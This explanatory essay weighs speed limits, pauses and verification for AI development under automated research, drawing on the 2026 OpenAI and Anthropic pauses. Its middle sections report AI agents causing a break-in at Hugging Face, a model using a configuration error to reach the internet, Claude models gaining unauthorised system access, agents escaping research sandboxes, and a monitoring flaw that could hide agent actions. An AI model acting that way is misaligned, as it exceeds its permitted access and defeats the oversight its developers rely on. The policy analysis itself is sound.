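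Davidson leans towards the reverse approach of halting the construction of chips and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. This has drawbacks too. With more chips, developers can use large models that reason in readable text, whereas software gains may come from smaller models whose reasoning people can't read. Hidden projects can also copy software more easily than chips. Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer, but he favours letting software improve first because a government can add chips later much more easily than it can persuade people to destroy them.

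Amodei wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, with outside evaluators working inside each company to confirm that they do. He argues that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to improve alignment. Under Chan and colleagues' calibration, limiting progress to one doubling every 4.5 months gains a year after six doublings and nearly two years after nine. If AI becomes critically dangerous sooner than six doublings after full automation, companies would have to go slower than that to gain a full year.

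In November, Amodei proposed legislation that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", meaning AI building its own successors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also believes people can make the risks very small with the right choices, so his disagreement with Lifland is largely about how hard alignment is. A cap might provide enough time if alignment needs only an extra year or two, but if it needs many years, a much lower cap or a stop would be necessary.

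Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could limit how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period, require companies to monitor their automated research, and develop ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres. They also warn that a government could misuse these powers to slow every company except one it favours.

Ord suggests setting monthly speed limits. To keep software quality from doubling faster than every 4.5 months, the limit would be about 17% a month. Such a limit needs a measure that reflects what makes AI dangerous and a rule for progress that arrives in jumps. A company that trains one new model every nine months could make each four times as good as the last and still stay within the limit on average. The first clear sign of danger could then appear in a model that was already beyond containment. Ord's enforced pauses at particular capability levels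 could prevent this only if developers had to stop and test a model partway through its training.

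## Whether developers and governments could slow down at that point

A company that slows down has to stop work it considers valuable while its rivals may carry on. Until 2026, there was little evidence on whether a leading AI company would do this. OpenAI and Anthropic then suspended parts of their research, and both have described what they stopped and why.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's first pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then paused reinforcement learning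 for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), 39 days after learning that its own agents were responsible for the break-in.

Much of OpenAI's work continued during the pause, including smaller training runs, other research and products for customers, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the pause would delay later releases but not the next one. The new safeguards include monitoring, which will continue to add roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

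In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and they succeeded by using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration mistakes in OpenAI's own services. The company fixed these weaknesses and blocked internet access during training.

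METR and Redwood Research had separately found other weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that three weeks after training resumed, the two organisations had still not verified the fixes.

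During the same pause, OpenAI also halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Halting a release protects the public from a model, but it doesn't necessarily slow research, because the company can still use the model internally.

Anthropic paused some of its AI training over the summer after Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that it suspended reinforcement learning in its higher-risk training environments for several weeks while it built a program to detect and block escape attempts. Anthropic also suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, though some environments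 were still waiting for a person to review them.

Anthropic had also slowed down in April, before any of these incidents. It was producing training environments faster than it could check them, so it froze all changes to them for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. This is a small example of research outpacing oversight, and the company paused without an accident prompting it.

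Each company paused only the parts of its work that it could not trust, according to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*. METR's investigation at Anthropic, which overlapped with the summer pause, still found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. A company can evidently pause part of its work for several weeks and still speed up overall.

The most recent slowdown began in November, when Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei announced this on 30 November and said no incident had caused it. The company is using the time to improve security and alignment, and may extend the delay. It has moved dozens of engineers to this work and plans to move more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, and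 Amodei expects them to make up for some of the lost time.

Anthropic has also adopted a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it won't use the model to improve the capabilities of future ones, though safety research is exempt. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He argues that even if it took six more generations of Claude for AI to reach a critical level, the waits would hardly matter because they would add up to only 12 weeks.

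Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If training a model takes three months, a 14-day wait allows about three and a half rounds a year in which each model helps build the next, while a wait of 60 to 90 days allows between two and two and a half. The difference grows as training gets faster, but however short training became, a 60-day wait would allow at most six rounds a year, compared with 26 for a 14-day wait. Older models could continue the research during the wait, so progress would slow rather than stop.

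Anthropic's November delay is the closest example of the kind of slowdown that would be needed when automated research begins, because the company acted before an accident. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities surpassed its ability to control them, but it removed this promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the new policy, which includes a public list of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. The goals are not hard commitments, though Anthropic says that missing them would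 reflect poorly on the company.

Anthropic reasoned that a developer who pauses alone may make the world less safe, because if the others carry on without strong safeguards, the least careful of them determine how fast development goes, and the developer who paused has less influence over what happens next. The promise was also weaker than it looked, because the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

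But every developer can use this reasoning. If each would pause only when the others did, and none can be sure that the others will, all of them continue even if all would prefer to stop. A company can help break this deadlock by promising in advance to pause, especially if the promise takes effect only when others make the same one.

There is some evidence that companies copy one another's safety measures. Amodei says he has told new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always took more interest in it. OpenAI also matched Anthropic's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But giving evaluators access is a far smaller sacrifice than losing months of research, so it is uncertain whether rivals would copy a long pause.

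Without a binding promise, the length of a pause depends on what a company's leaders consider sufficient. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner called the company's August pause a positive sign. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), she describes pacing as companies taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than as a fixed delay. Axios adds that market pressure will affect how long such efforts last, and that several leaders of OpenAI's safety work had recently left.

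Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after it announced its November delay, according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. The shares had been on the market for less than two weeks. Investors might react very differently if Anthropic delayed for a year while a competitor took its customers.

### How long a leader can wait

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the same passage, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he estimated that these companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download, lag roughly four months behind the best closed ones.

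Companies also overtake each other quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. A leading company that stops for six weeks may therefore lose its lead before it resumes.

A company that is four months ahead can wait at most four months before a rival reaches the same point. That limit stays the same when progress accelerates, but the four months then represent a much larger gain in capability. The table uses Chan and colleagues' calibration and assumes that the rival follows the same path four months later.

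| Leader's position | Rival's distance behind, in doublings | Leader's advantage in software quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before the acceleration | 0.9 | 1.9-fold |
| Four doublings after full automation | 1.8 | 3.5-fold |
| Eight doublings after | 3.9 | 15-fold |
| Twelve doublings after | 7.0 | 120-fold |

A leader who stops for four months before the acceleration gives up an advantage of less than twofold. After eight doublings, the same pause gives up a fifteenfold advantage, which a company or government would find much harder to accept. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one. Such a lead can be dangerous, because rivals who expect it might take or threaten pre-emptive action.

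Stopping would still be worthwhile. Suppose the first clear sign of danger appears in the leader's model after eight doublings, and AI becomes uncontainable four doublings later. Without a pause, the warning window is 1.4 months. If the leader stops at once and its rival carries on, the rival needs four months to reach the same point and another 1.4 months to reach uncontainable AI. The warning window grows to 5.4 months, nearly four times as long, but the outcome then depends on the rival, who may be less careful.

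Developers could slow down for longer if more of them took part. One company acting alone has a few months at most. If all the American companies slowed down together, they could use their whole lead over China, which Amodei puts at 6 to 12 months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the lead is larger than that, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further by itself. The four-month lag of open models suggests a smaller lead, since many of the best ones are Chinese. But a developer that learns from the leader's published methods and outputs can follow more closely than it could by working alone, so a short lag doesn't prove that it could take over the lead.

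Amodei notes that some forms of coordination that would help American companies slow down are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally aims to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei also wants to keep restrictions on chip exports to China and limit Chinese companies' remote use of data centres, which could lengthen the American lead. This would give the United States more time to slow down, but might make China less willing to do the same.

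### Progress after a pause

A pause may delay progress by less than its length because chips and ideas accumulate while it lasts. Suppose Anthropic's smaller projects produce two-thirds of the improvements the company would otherwise have found during its six-week delay. A model it starts training in January then includes four weeks of progress that a model started in November would have missed. The company ends up only two weeks behind where it would have been, and the new model is a larger step up from the previous one.

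How much this matters depends on the purpose of the pause. If Anthropic needs six weeks to secure its computers against theft and escape, it gets all six weeks for that work, whatever happens to its research. If the purpose is to give society more time before dangerous capabilities arrive, only the two weeks count.

Governments could limit the pace of AI development after a pause as well as during it. According to Diario TI, Amodei favours laws that would block training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved accordingly. He prefers this to a cap on computing power, which would still let better ideas accumulate. A capability threshold would apply whatever the source of the improvement, but he doesn't propose specific thresholds.

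### Checking that others have slowed down

A company or government that slows down needs to know whether its rivals are doing the same. Outsiders find this hard to judge, even when a company announces a pause. Some readers of OpenAI's August announcement wondered whether a company could claim to be pausing for safety when its training run had actually gone badly.

The most detailed proposals concern large numbers of chips, which are easier to find than software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) examines how states could check compliance with rules for AI development that uses thousands of high-end chips, while protecting each other's secrets. It describes six largely independent methods. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes.

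Several methods of detecting violations can work well together even if each is unreliable. If six methods each had an independent one-in-three chance of detecting a violation, a violator would escape them all about 9% of the time. However, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against a determined opponent. A country that wanted such checks ready before an acceleration would have to start building them well in advance.

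Chip monitoring would also reveal more about large training runs than about research. An automated research project could test many ideas on a small number of chips, and its improvements could reduce the compute needed for later training. Inspectors could find a hidden training run and still miss the research that made it possible, so they would also need to know what companies use their chips for.

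Amodei proposes putting evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access", much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, which shows that outsiders with access can find things a company has missed. But Mowshowitz argues that the companies have not given evaluators all the access that term implies, partly because they have trade secrets to protect. That will be a greater problem if the secrets concern the methods that speed up research. Evaluators inside American companies also can't check on a Chinese company or a secret government project.

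### The costs of delay and the risk of abuse

Slowing AI progress also delays its benefits. Amodei expects AI to make most major diseases curable within 5 to 10 years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, a two-year slowdown would lead to many deaths that faster progress would have prevented. He still thinks the reduction in risk is worth the delay.

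That trade is easier to defend for a delay of months than for one of decades. Existing AI can also keep producing benefits during a delay. In OpenAI's August pause, for example, customers could still use its products, and the company kept working on them. The losses come from improvements arriving later, and they are smaller if researchers can get much of the medical benefit from existing models.

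Governments could also misuse the power to stop AI development. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also argues that regulating companies rich enough to employ many lawyers lets them write the rules and keep out competitors.

In June, Amodei had proposed letting the government block models only over four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) notes that he also wanted protection against political favouritism. His November proposal would apply only to frontier companies, which partly answers the worry about smaller competitors. It would also let regulators block training and internal use as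 well as releases. A government needs this wider power to slow automated research, because the research happens before any release, but the same power would make political favouritism more damaging.

### What governments and companies have agreed to

Many people inside the industry now say publicly that it should slow down. By the end of August, some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, which calls for more coordination. Anthropic said the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace "as soon as possible". A few hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Each proposal would bind competitors too, so supporting one puts a company at less of a disadvantage than slowing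 down alone.

Existing agreements are weaker. In September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditing rather than the pace of research. The United States and China also took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and agreed to further talks. The hotline could let each government learn of a dangerous incident sooner, but it doesn't require either to slow down.

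Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Casar considers slowing down insufficient, and that AI safety experts argue Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's proposed slowdown would not prevent the most dangerous advances. Supporters of a ban and supporters of a slowdown agree that companies' own measures are not enough, but they want different laws.

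A government that waits for an acceleration before choosing between these laws may pass one too late. In Chan and colleagues' calibration, four doublings take 12.5 months once research is fully automated. If legislators took a year of that time to pass a speed limit, companies and inspectors would have only about two weeks left.
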